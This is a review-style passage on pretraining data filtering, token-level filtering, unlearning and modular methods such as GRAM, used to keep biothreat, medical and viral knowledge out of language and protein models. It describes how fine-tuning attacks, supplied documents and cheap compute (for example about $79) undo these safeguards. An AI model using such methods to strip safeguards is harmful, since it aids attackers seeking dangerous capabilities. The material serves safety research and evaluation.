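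Later studies, with one notable exception, have mostly confirmed that unlearning is easier to reverse. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fine-tuning unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and testing them on 255 others. With well-chosen training settings, this attack succeeded against every unlearning method tested.

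In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), however, a new combination of methods cut a similar model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.0% to 22.8%. Deeb and Roger's attack, which tests whether old knowledge is still in the weights, raised it only to 26.4%. This attack does not measure how well the model would resist training on 305 million tokens of papers that teach the subject from scratch.

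A developer may be able to make filtering harder to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with gradient ascent on medicine, the unwanted subject. An attacker who fine-tuned the finished 1-billion-parameter model on medical papers needed more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone to make it predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Gradient ascent is easy to reverse when a developer applies it to a finished model, so the timing seems to matter a great deal.

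### When a document supplies the answer

Filtering did not stop models from using information that was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers. The questions were meant to be hard for nonexperts but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The models took the test once without the abstracts and once with them.

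The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. They had enough general reading ability to find an answer in a passage on a subject they had never been trained on, and the filter was designed to preserve that ability.

Circuit breaking did much better here, because it interferes with a model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. A filtered model with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt. But an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model first and then supply the abstracts. None of the defenses in *Deep Ignorance* withstood that combination, because fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the abstracts supplied the information the filter had taken out.

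A company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of this weakness by training one filtered model for everybody and giving approved biologists access to a database of the papers removed from its training data. An attacker who got past the model's refusals but not into the database would find much less to extract.

### False biology did not help

The team also tried training the models on false information about biology. An attacker would then presumably have to correct the errors as well as supply the missing knowledge.

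Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two altered versions of the threat-related papers. One replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that a nonexpert would not notice. The other was near-nonsense full of high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed each version into the annealing data of a strongly filtered model.

During the fine-tuning attacks, these models learned slightly more slowly on the multiple-choice measure. On the other measures, the false papers did not help and often raised scores on the threat-related questions. False statements should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced unconnected errors, and that a coherent set of false beliefs might have been harder to undo. Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic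 documents, so the failure may be specific to this way of writing them.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then compared filtered and unfiltered models trained from scratch on the same number of examples. They reported that filtering reduced harmful capabilities by 33%, with no significant loss on tests of science, mathematics, code, prose or general knowledge.

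The underlying change is small. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or 2.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues divided this by the most that a perfect filter could have removed. Guessing scores 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance:

reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

If the model guessed at random whenever it lacked the relevant knowledge, it had that knowledge for about 12 questions in 100 without the filter and about 8 with it. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so the filter reduced the number of questions answered from knowledge by roughly 28% to 39%.

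The true share of knowledge removed could be higher if some of the questions can be guessed from their options, as in WMDP-Bio. For example, if a model without this knowledge would score 28%, the filter removed 2.9 of 5.7 points, or about half.

By the same formula, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 50% of the knowledge on the robust version of WMDP-Bio and 84% on the cloze version. The strong filter removed 42% and 100%, respectively. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different models and covered different subjects. Chen and colleagues also don't say how much text they deleted, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's filter was less accurate or just deleted less text.

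The team tried six methods of classifying text. They scored all but one, a simple search for listed names, on synthetic documents by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the unwanted content, did best at 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Running the larger model on the whole corpus would have been too expensive, so the team tried it as a second check after the smaller one.

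A model trained on data filtered with the second check scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues think real web pages may differ too much from their synthetic test documents. A classifier's test scores can therefore be a poor guide to what the finished model will know, which is a good reason to train the model both with and without the filter. The researchers chose to use the small classifier alone. They did not test whether fine-tuning or supplied documents would undo the filter's effect.

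Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) describes filtering as "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge. The company has since worked with AE Studio on an alternative called GRAM, which adds small groups of neurons to a model and steers what the model learns from dangerous text into those neurons. A developer can later delete a group or leave it in for approved users.

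*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared GRAM with filtering and an unlearning method on subjects including virology and cybersecurity. Filtering and GRAM both resisted malicious fine-tuning well, while the unlearned model recovered nearly all the knowledge it had been trained to forget.

They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Filtering reduced larger models' ability to predict virology text more, and larger models regained less of that ability from fine-tuning. This is evidence against the worry that larger models will work out what a filter removes, although the tests measured text prediction rather than help with a task, and the best commercial models are far larger.

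Filtering did worse when the researchers hid the labels on half of the data, because the unlabelled dangerous text stayed in the filtered corpus. In that test, GRAM isolated the dangerous knowledge much better than filtering did. Filtering's advantage over unlearning therefore depends on finding most of the unwanted text.

### Models that can look things up or work them out

Filtering's failure to stop a model from using documents it is given matters more now that models work as agents. In a 2025 footnote, *Deep Ignorance* argued that a filtered model with a search tool would add little danger, since an attacker could use the tool without the model.

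O'Brien, who led the work on filtering, no longer accepts that argument (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, 2026). He says it was based too much on the chatbots of the time. He can program, yet he still gains enormously from agents that run his experiments around the clock, and an attacker who could read the papers without help might gain in the same way.

O'Brien now worries that the paper was "too rosy" and that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. He gives the example of Moonshot, a Chinese developer that cut hacking data from its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). He thinks Moonshot's results on its own benchmarks look weak.

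A model may not need a search tool to recover the missing facts. A commenter on O'Brien's original announcement of the paper argued that a good reasoner could work them out from general physics and chemistry. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove those subjects too or make the model worse at solving problems. The commenter accepted that models in 2025 were poor at this kind of reconstruction, but that weakness will offer less protection as models improve. Anthropic likewise considers it an open problem that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

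Another argument is that filtering is redundant. To stop a model from using a dangerous paper it finds online, a developer has to monitor what the model reads and writes, or train it to decline. If those safeguards work, they should also stop the model from using dangerous knowledge it has memorized.

The best defense of filtering is that other safeguards sometimes fail, and a filter makes an attack slower and easier to notice. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Roland and colleagues' post argues this using the example of a filtered model that could derive weapon instructions after reading a large amount of virology. Processing millions of tokens takes computing power, and the company running the model can spot the material before the model answers. If a model has already memorized the subject, a short question may be enough to get the instructions.

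That reply is much weaker for open-weight models, because nobody monitors a model that runs on an attacker's computer. With these models, a filter can only increase the work and the amount of good text an attacker needs. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to help for a while, but thinks developers should invest in ways to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt, even after fine-tuning.

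Researchers don't yet know how much a filter would slow down a capable agent. The test with abstracts amounts to a perfect search, since each prompt contained the one passage with the answer. In a real attack, the agent would have to find many documents, judge which were reliable and combine them, and it might do that badly if its model had no background in the subject.

OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss came closer to real conditions because it combined fine-tuning with web browsing. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the resulting model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High level for biological risk. But without an unfiltered version to compare it with, outsiders cannot tell how much the filter contributed to this result.

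## Removing medical text token by token

The biothreat filters kept or deleted whole documents. If a town history has one paragraph on a cholera outbreak, such a filter must either delete the whole history or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that removes only the unwanted tokens.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could afford to train would learn too little about weapons to measure a filter's effect. They aimed to remove medicine but keep biology, the most closely related subject. Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

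Only about 23% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web text used in the study, had no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but about half of the tokens in those documents were not medical. Models can also learn a surprising amount from scattered tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, yet the model picked up basic French from phrases quoted in them.

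### Two ways to hide a token

Take this invented sentence:

> The bridge opened a year late because its chief engineer developed sepsis from a leg wound and needed intravenous antibiotics.

Suppose a classifier marks "sepsis from a leg wound" and "intravenous antibiotics" as medical. With loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence but does not learn to predict the marked tokens. It still sees them when it predicts the words that follow, so it may learn something about what they mean. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each marked token, so the model sees roughly this:

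> The bridge opened a year late because its chief engineer developed HIDDEN and needed HIDDEN.

Removal hides more, but it leaves the model to learn from text with holes in it.

Labelled tokens are harder to get than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. This tool breaks the model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They had language models describe the features and pick out the medical ones. About 600 of the medical features had reliable descriptions. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, or just one if the token was next to a medical one. The looser rule for neighbors is meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

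Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire corpus would have taken too much computation, so they used these labels to train a smaller classifier. It reads text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. A pair of 61-million-parameter models trained for this task reached an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. The final pair, with 224 million parameters each, reached 0.89. By the usual rules of thumb, running that pair over a corpus takes about 8% as much computation as training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on it. This percentage falls as the model being trained gets larger, if the classifier stays the same size.

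### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical articles. A difference in prediction error is hard to interpret, so they converted it into a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, its slowdown is 30. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was roughly 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

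The slowdown increased with model size for both filters. Larger filtered models still got better at predicting medical text, but unfiltered models improved faster. Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters for the subjects they removed, including cybersecurity and nuclear physics. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines the question for models trained on proteins.

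The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. Each model trained on tokens in proportion to its size, so computation grew with the square of the size, and the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/890 as much as the largest. The 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' curve to far less computation than any of them used.

The two filters had much more similar results on multiple-choice tests. With either one, the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on Indian and American medical exam questions and lost almost nothing on other subjects, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. The filters differed more when the models wrote their own answers to health questions that people type into search engines. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct, as graded by a language model,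 while document filtering reduced correctness less. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food, and the model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media.

The researchers trained 521-million-parameter models with each filter at settings that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, the token-filtered models predicted biology papers better.

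### Labelling errors and stricter filters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering errors, cost and damage to data quality among the main difficulties with cleaning large datasets. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with their original labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained more models. Flipping 5% of labels, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective, although each further increase mattered less.

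A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by making it flag more text. This removes almost all the medical text and much other text, but some biology remains, and a large enough model can learn biology from less text. In models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters improved the balance between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as the models grew, but they also made every model worse at predicting ordinary text.

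Glarou and Jaggi chose a strict filter for the same reason when they trained their models on text filtered to exclude medicine. Their document classifier would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus at the threshold with the best F1. They used a stricter threshold that removed 20% of all tokens, which caught 99% of medical documents but lowered precision to 45%.

Rough labels were less of a problem than wrong ones. Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, and a token classifier trained on those labels worked only slightly worse as a filter. They also trained token and document classifiers on labels from a much weaker classifier. The token classifiers were more accurate than the weak one, while the document classifiers were less accurate. These results may matter for subjects where expert labels are scarce.

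Filtering also has to start early. When the researchers masked medical text only after the first 40% of training, the filter was about ten times less effective. In Hubble, however, models forgot inserted passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, so knowledge of a broad subject apparently lasts longer than the wording of a single passage.

A more basic problem is that the classifier looks for tokens about medicine, which are not always the ones a model learns medicine from, since some useful text may not look medical. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether filtering can limit skills that are closely intertwined with beneficial ones, as attacking computer systems is with defending them. Medicine and biology overlap too, but a security lesson may explain a break-in and its prevention in the same sentence, so filtering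 single tokens would not help.

### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

Developers usually want a model to decline dangerous questions, even if it could only answer them with nonsense. A common objection to filtering is that a model has to know a subject to recognize questions about it. Research on toxic text partly supports this, since models that saw less of it in training were worse at recognizing it.

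Rathi and Radford tested the objection by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer general ones, then trying them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

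Their explanation is that a model trained with token removal only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is different because the model also learns the same words from harmless sentences, so it has to judge how a writer uses them. The explanation fits a second test of whether small models' activations distinguished neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Token-filtered models could separate medicine from everything else about as well as unfiltered models, but they were much worse at telling the two medical fields apart. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all virology questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about making viruses more dangerous and still answer ones about vaccines.

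Document filtering did poorly partly because the models were trained to refuse with a sentence. When the researchers trained them to output a single refusal marker instead, the document-filtered model rarely refused general questions and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Attackers can easily remove refusal training from an open-weight model, so it is mainly useful for models that a company runs itself.

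### How much fine-tuning undoes a filter

An attacker starts with a model already trained on English, biology and much else, and has to add only what is missing. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that the attacker needs close to 7,000 times more computation.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until each predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took three times as many and undoing document filtering 1.5 times as many. Most of the advantage over unlearning therefore came from filtering tokens rather than whole documents.

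Before the attack, the RMU model was far worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models, but most of that difference disappeared within a few steps. Undoing each safeguard took a smaller fraction of the original amount of training in larger models, and that fraction fell fastest for RMU.

Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar attack on their own models. Their method, DETER, adds one step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps, which takes about 2% more computation. The table shows how many tokens of PubMed text, in millions, the attacker needed.

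| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

All of these amounts are too small for a model to learn medicine from. For the largest model, 0.10 million tokens is about 0.0005% of the pretraining text, or two to three fine-tuning steps.

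The likely explanation is that the attack mostly taught the models what a PubMed article looks like. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages and had not been taught this, so a filtered model could catch up on PubMed text with much less medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's results on medical exam questions support this explanation. When the document-filtered model with 521 million parameters caught up on PubMed text, it was no better at predicting the right answers than before the attack.

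DETER's advantage also depends on how it is measured. At 1 billion parameters, undoing DETER took nine times as much PubMed text as undoing token filtering. But when the researchers continued the attack to 16 million tokens, the two models answered the medical questions about equally well. Both models were small, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each version only once.

### Why the studies disagree about unlearning

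Rathi and Radford cite *Deep Ignorance* as finding that filtering was ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training. In their own results, document filtering had only a 1.5-fold advantage over RMU, and in Glarou and Jaggi's table RMU did better.

The reversal in the table occurs because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already trained on filtered text. Their result shows that RMU adds a little to filtering, not that RMU alone would do better.

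*Deep Ignorance* used a 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on far more text, and judged recovery mainly by questions about biological threats. Learning the facts needed to answer those questions takes longer than picking up a journal's style. The paper's tenfold figure also compares filtering with a range of earlier safeguards, not with RMU in particular.

A third comparison avoids the problem of style by using Wikipedia for both training and attack. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then tried to restore it by training on Wikipedia's biology articles. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, an unlearning method, and 85 million after document filtering. It took 92 million after a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The corpus had about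 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker had to supply at least 60% as much as the filter had removed.

Filtering did better than unlearning alone against all the attacks, but the size of its advantage varies too much to generalize from one study to another. The tests that require facts are the most relevant to a developer worried about weapons, and in those the advantage was roughly seven- to tenfold.

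### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking to handle unwanted text that a filter would miss. The method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, this part consisted of 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens.

Training then depends on the label:

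1. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved part.
2. Some of the text that is clearly harmless trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off, so that the model learns to work without it.
3. All other text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The method helps with unlabelled text because a part of the model that is already good at a subject tends to learn more from further text on it. Once labelled biology text has made the reserved part good at biology, that part also does much of the learning from biology articles that the classifier missed. The researchers checked this in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Even without labels, Spanish text changed the reserved part more than English text did.

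In one test, researchers left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

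Filtering could match the method's removal of Spanish only when it found every Spanish story. On English, filtering was generally better.

The errors in the Wikipedia test were more realistic because articles on other subjects often contain some biology. The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would have needed to match the filtered model on each kind of text, so a high number means a large loss of knowledge.

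| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A figure of 95% corresponds to a 20-fold slowdown, and 99% to a 100-fold slowdown. The filtered models improved on general subjects because they were trained with the same amount of computation on a corpus containing more text on those subjects. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and did much less damage to related subjects than the stricter filter, but it made general training about 5% less efficient.

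The method was about as hard to undo as filtering, taking 92 million tokens. But it may only have hidden some of the biology. Shilov and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of biology came back faster at first than that of a filtered model that was equally good at general subjects.

GRAM, a method from AE Studio and Anthropic, applies the same idea to several subjects at once. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four specialized subjects. With every label correct, GRAM and filtering removed about the same amount. GRAM's advantage was that a single training run gave 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of subjects present or absent, while filtering needs a separate run for each version.

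To compare the methods with half of the labels hidden, the researchers scored each one by how far through training the unfiltered model was when it could predict the unwanted text equally well. GRAM did clearly better, scoring 0.60 against the filtered model's 0.85 (lower is better). But a score of 0.60 corresponds to a slowdown of only 1.7, which suggests that a good deal of ability remained, although the score is not calculated in quite the same way as Rathi and Radford's slowdown.

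A simpler method is to train a filtered model and then add a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA adapter, for each subject. This did as well as GRAM when all the labels were correct. With half the labels missing, it scored 0.85, the same as filtering, because the unlabelled text had already gone into the main model.

In both the Spanish test and the GRAM test, the missing labels were a random sample. Some examples of every kind of virology text would therefore have kept their labels, and the virology neurons could specialize in all of them. A real classifier might miss an entire topic, such as lab protocols written as casual forum posts, and leave the reserved neurons with no labeled examples of it to learn from. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. They also point out that the advantage of GRAM and filtering grows with model size only relative to an unfiltered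 model of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects that were meant to be removed.

These methods are most attractive when a developer can't label the data reliably or wants to offer different versions to different users. If the developer has good labels and plans to release only one version, filtering is simpler and doesn't change how the model trains. Nobody has yet shown how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model.

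## Removing viral proteins from biology models

Developers of biology models can keep viral proteins and genes out of the training data mostly by looking up labels, because public databases record which organism each one comes from. Filtering text is harder because it relies on classifiers to predict what each passage is about, and it works less well when they miss passages.

### How a model learns from proteins

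A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists represent each of the 20 standard kinds with a letter, so they can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. Training hides some of the letters, and the model learns to predict them from the rest.

The model can do this because evolution leaves patterns in protein sequences. A change at an important position usually breaks the protein, so related species tend to have the same letter there, while other positions vary freely. A model that learns these patterns also learns which changes a protein can tolerate and something about how it folds.

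Scientists use such models to predict the effects of mutations and to design new proteins. EvolutionaryScale reports that its model ESM3 designed a glowing protein that differs from the closest natural one at 96 of its 229 positions. The same capabilities could help someone alter a virus, but they also help with defense. BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier ESM model on coronavirus proteins to spot dangerous variants, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

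EvolutionaryScale released the weights of a small version, ESM3-open. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says the company removed virus data from the training set as a safety measure, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

Evo 2, an open-weight model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and the chipmaker Nvidia, learns from DNA instead of proteins. Its training data leaves out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). The developers did not want an openly shared model to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

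Both filters made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. But Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that fine-tuning could restore some of the ability Evo 2 lacked. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the filter's effect they had undone.

### Twenty-three models and four filters

An October 2026 study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, makes that comparison for proteins. Aaron Maiwald, Roderick McNeill and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, trained 23 models from scratch, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. All used the design of ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens (one token is one amino acid).

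The team compared unfiltered models with models trained using four filters, each of which removes everything the narrower ones do.

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and proteins from other organisms that resemble viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

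Viruses and the organisms they infect often share genes, so a model could learn about a viral protein from a similar one labelled as bacterial or human. The widest filter addresses this problem, which is much like the problem of near copies in text. At 3 billion parameters, the team trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest filters.

The first of three tests hides one amino acid at a time and measures the model's average loss (−log p, where p is the probability the model gives the hidden amino acid).

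The second test asks how a mutation affects a protein. The model's score for a mutation is

score = log P(new amino acid) − log P(original amino acid)

The researchers ranked mutations by this score and compared the ranking with one based on laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the third test, they used the model's internal calculations to predict which amino acids that are far apart along the chain touch when it folds.

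### Larger models lost more

This table shows how removing all viruses changed the results on viral proteins.

| Model size | Loss | Mutation correlation | Precision on contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | +0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

The largest filtered model's loss was 0.173 higher than the unfiltered model's, which means it typically gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability. The two smallest models, with 8 million and 35 million parameters, lost very little performance. The drop in mutation correlation at 150 million parameters could be due to chance.

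Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and the mutation correlation by less than 0.009. The largest filtered model predicted contacts in non-viral proteins slightly better than the unfiltered one. Few text filters have separated two subjects this well.

The filter had a larger effect on larger models, as it did for medical text, because unfiltered models improved more with size. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it.

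Widening the filter also had a larger effect in larger models. Removing proteins that resemble viral ones, in addition to all viral proteins, raised the loss by a further 0.036 at 650 million parameters and 0.086 at 3 billion. Larger models apparently learn more about viruses from similar non-viral proteins, so filtering by label alone leaves in more data they can learn from.

The researchers trained each model only once, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance. They also stopped after less than a third of the training steps used for the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening then, which suggests that longer training would have increased the effect.

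### Mostly an effect on retroviruses

The protection is narrower than the averages suggest. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss on viral proteins, while the next-largest contributor accounted for less than 7%.

Retroviruses made up 18% of the viral test proteins but only about 3% of the viral sequences that the filter removed, so the average depends heavily on how the team put the test together. Based on the published figures, the loss rose by roughly 0.75 on retroviral proteins and about 0.05 on the others.

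The mutation test gave similar results. The correlation fell by an average of 0.342 in the six retrovirus experiments. Without those, the average drop across the viral experiments would be about 0.07 instead of 0.124. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the largest model had got worse.

This is probably because a filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins far better than those of any other virus family, so performance could fall furthest there. A small drop for another family doesn't mean that the filtered model predicts its proteins well, because in many cases the unfiltered model didn't predict them well either.

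At 650 million parameters, proteins from viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens contributed only about 5% of the total effect, which weakens the case for using the filter to reduce the risk of a pandemic. ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than several other protein models, and a filter might remove more ability from a better one. The ESM team has since moved to the nonprofit Biohub and released newer open models, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), but the study did not cover them.

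### Undoing the filter for $79

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. They counted a model as recovered when its average score matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. The hardest case was restoring a 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict hidden amino acids, which took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations).

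To convert this into money, they assumed that an H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at 34% of its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second and rents for $4 an hour. For the upper figure,

time = 24 × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,000 seconds ≈ 20 hours

cost ≈ 20 hours × $4 ≈ $79

The lower figure comes to about 12 hours and $47. The range is wide because the team tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. By the same calculation, pretraining the model would cost about $19,000, so undoing the filter took less than half a percent of the original computation.

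The recovery seems to have been real, whereas it was probably superficial when attackers taught filtered language models to predict medical articles. The researchers gave the recovered and unfiltered models the same further training on laboratory measurements, and the two ended within 0.001 of each other on viral experiments they had not trained on. The filtered model was still 0.063 behind. Some individual viral experiments did not recover fully, and fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

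Smaller models took much less computation to restore, about $15 worth at 650 million parameters and under $2 at 150 million. Larger models learned faster from each example but had more to catch up on. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They are extrapolating from a few sizes, however, and even a hundredfold increase would bring the cost only to about $8,000.

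### Durable or cheap to undo

*Deep Ignorance* found that its biothreat filter withstood far more fine-tuning than safeguards added after training did. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning away the filter's effect on the 6.9-billion-parameter language model would cost less than $100, provided that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. They take the 17 hours on two H200 chips reported in *Deep Ignorance* to cover four fine-tuning runs, so one run takes close to 10 chip-hours and costs about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

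A rough check supports the estimate. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 305 million tokens should take about 12.6 exaFLOPs, or about 10 hours on an H100. Even if each run took 17 hours on two chips, the bill would be only $170.

But the $50 attack did not fully reverse the filter. Full recovery would cost more, though nobody has measured how much. The protein models, by contrast, did catch up on average.

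Filtering can be much more durable than other safeguards and still be cheap to undo. If 10,000 steps cost $50, removing a safeguard that fails after 300 steps costs $1.50. Filtering that lasts 10,000 steps is then more than 30 times as durable, but almost anyone who wants to undo it can still afford to. The ratio matters to a developer who has decided to release a model's weights and is choosing between safeguards. The total cost matters more when deciding whether to release them at all, and neither $50 nor $79 would deter a serious attacker.

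*The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing these models, concludes that tests before a model's release should account for abilities it could plausibly gain from additional data. A developer that tests only the filtered version could badly underestimate what the model could do with that data.

Spending $79 restores scores on prediction tests, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk. An attacker would also still need a laboratory and the skill to use it, so none of these prices shows how much it would cost to cause harm.

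### When the missing data are public

Defenders of filtering can reply, as *Deep Ignorance* does, that suitable data are harder to get than computing power. An attacker also needs the expertise to fine-tune a model. This reply is somewhat persuasive for language models, because the $100 estimate leaves out the work of finding reliable papers and turning them into training text.

The reply is much weaker for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, which is why Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate. Others can easily find viral proteins using the same labels that make them easy for a developer to remove. Lack of expertise is still a barrier for some people, but probably a shrinking one now that AI systems can do much of the programming.

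An attacker may not need to undo a filter if an unfiltered model is already available. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original ESM-2 was trained without viral filtering and that its weights are public. Filtering a new model adds protection only to the extent that the model would otherwise be better at virus-related tasks than the unfiltered ones already available.

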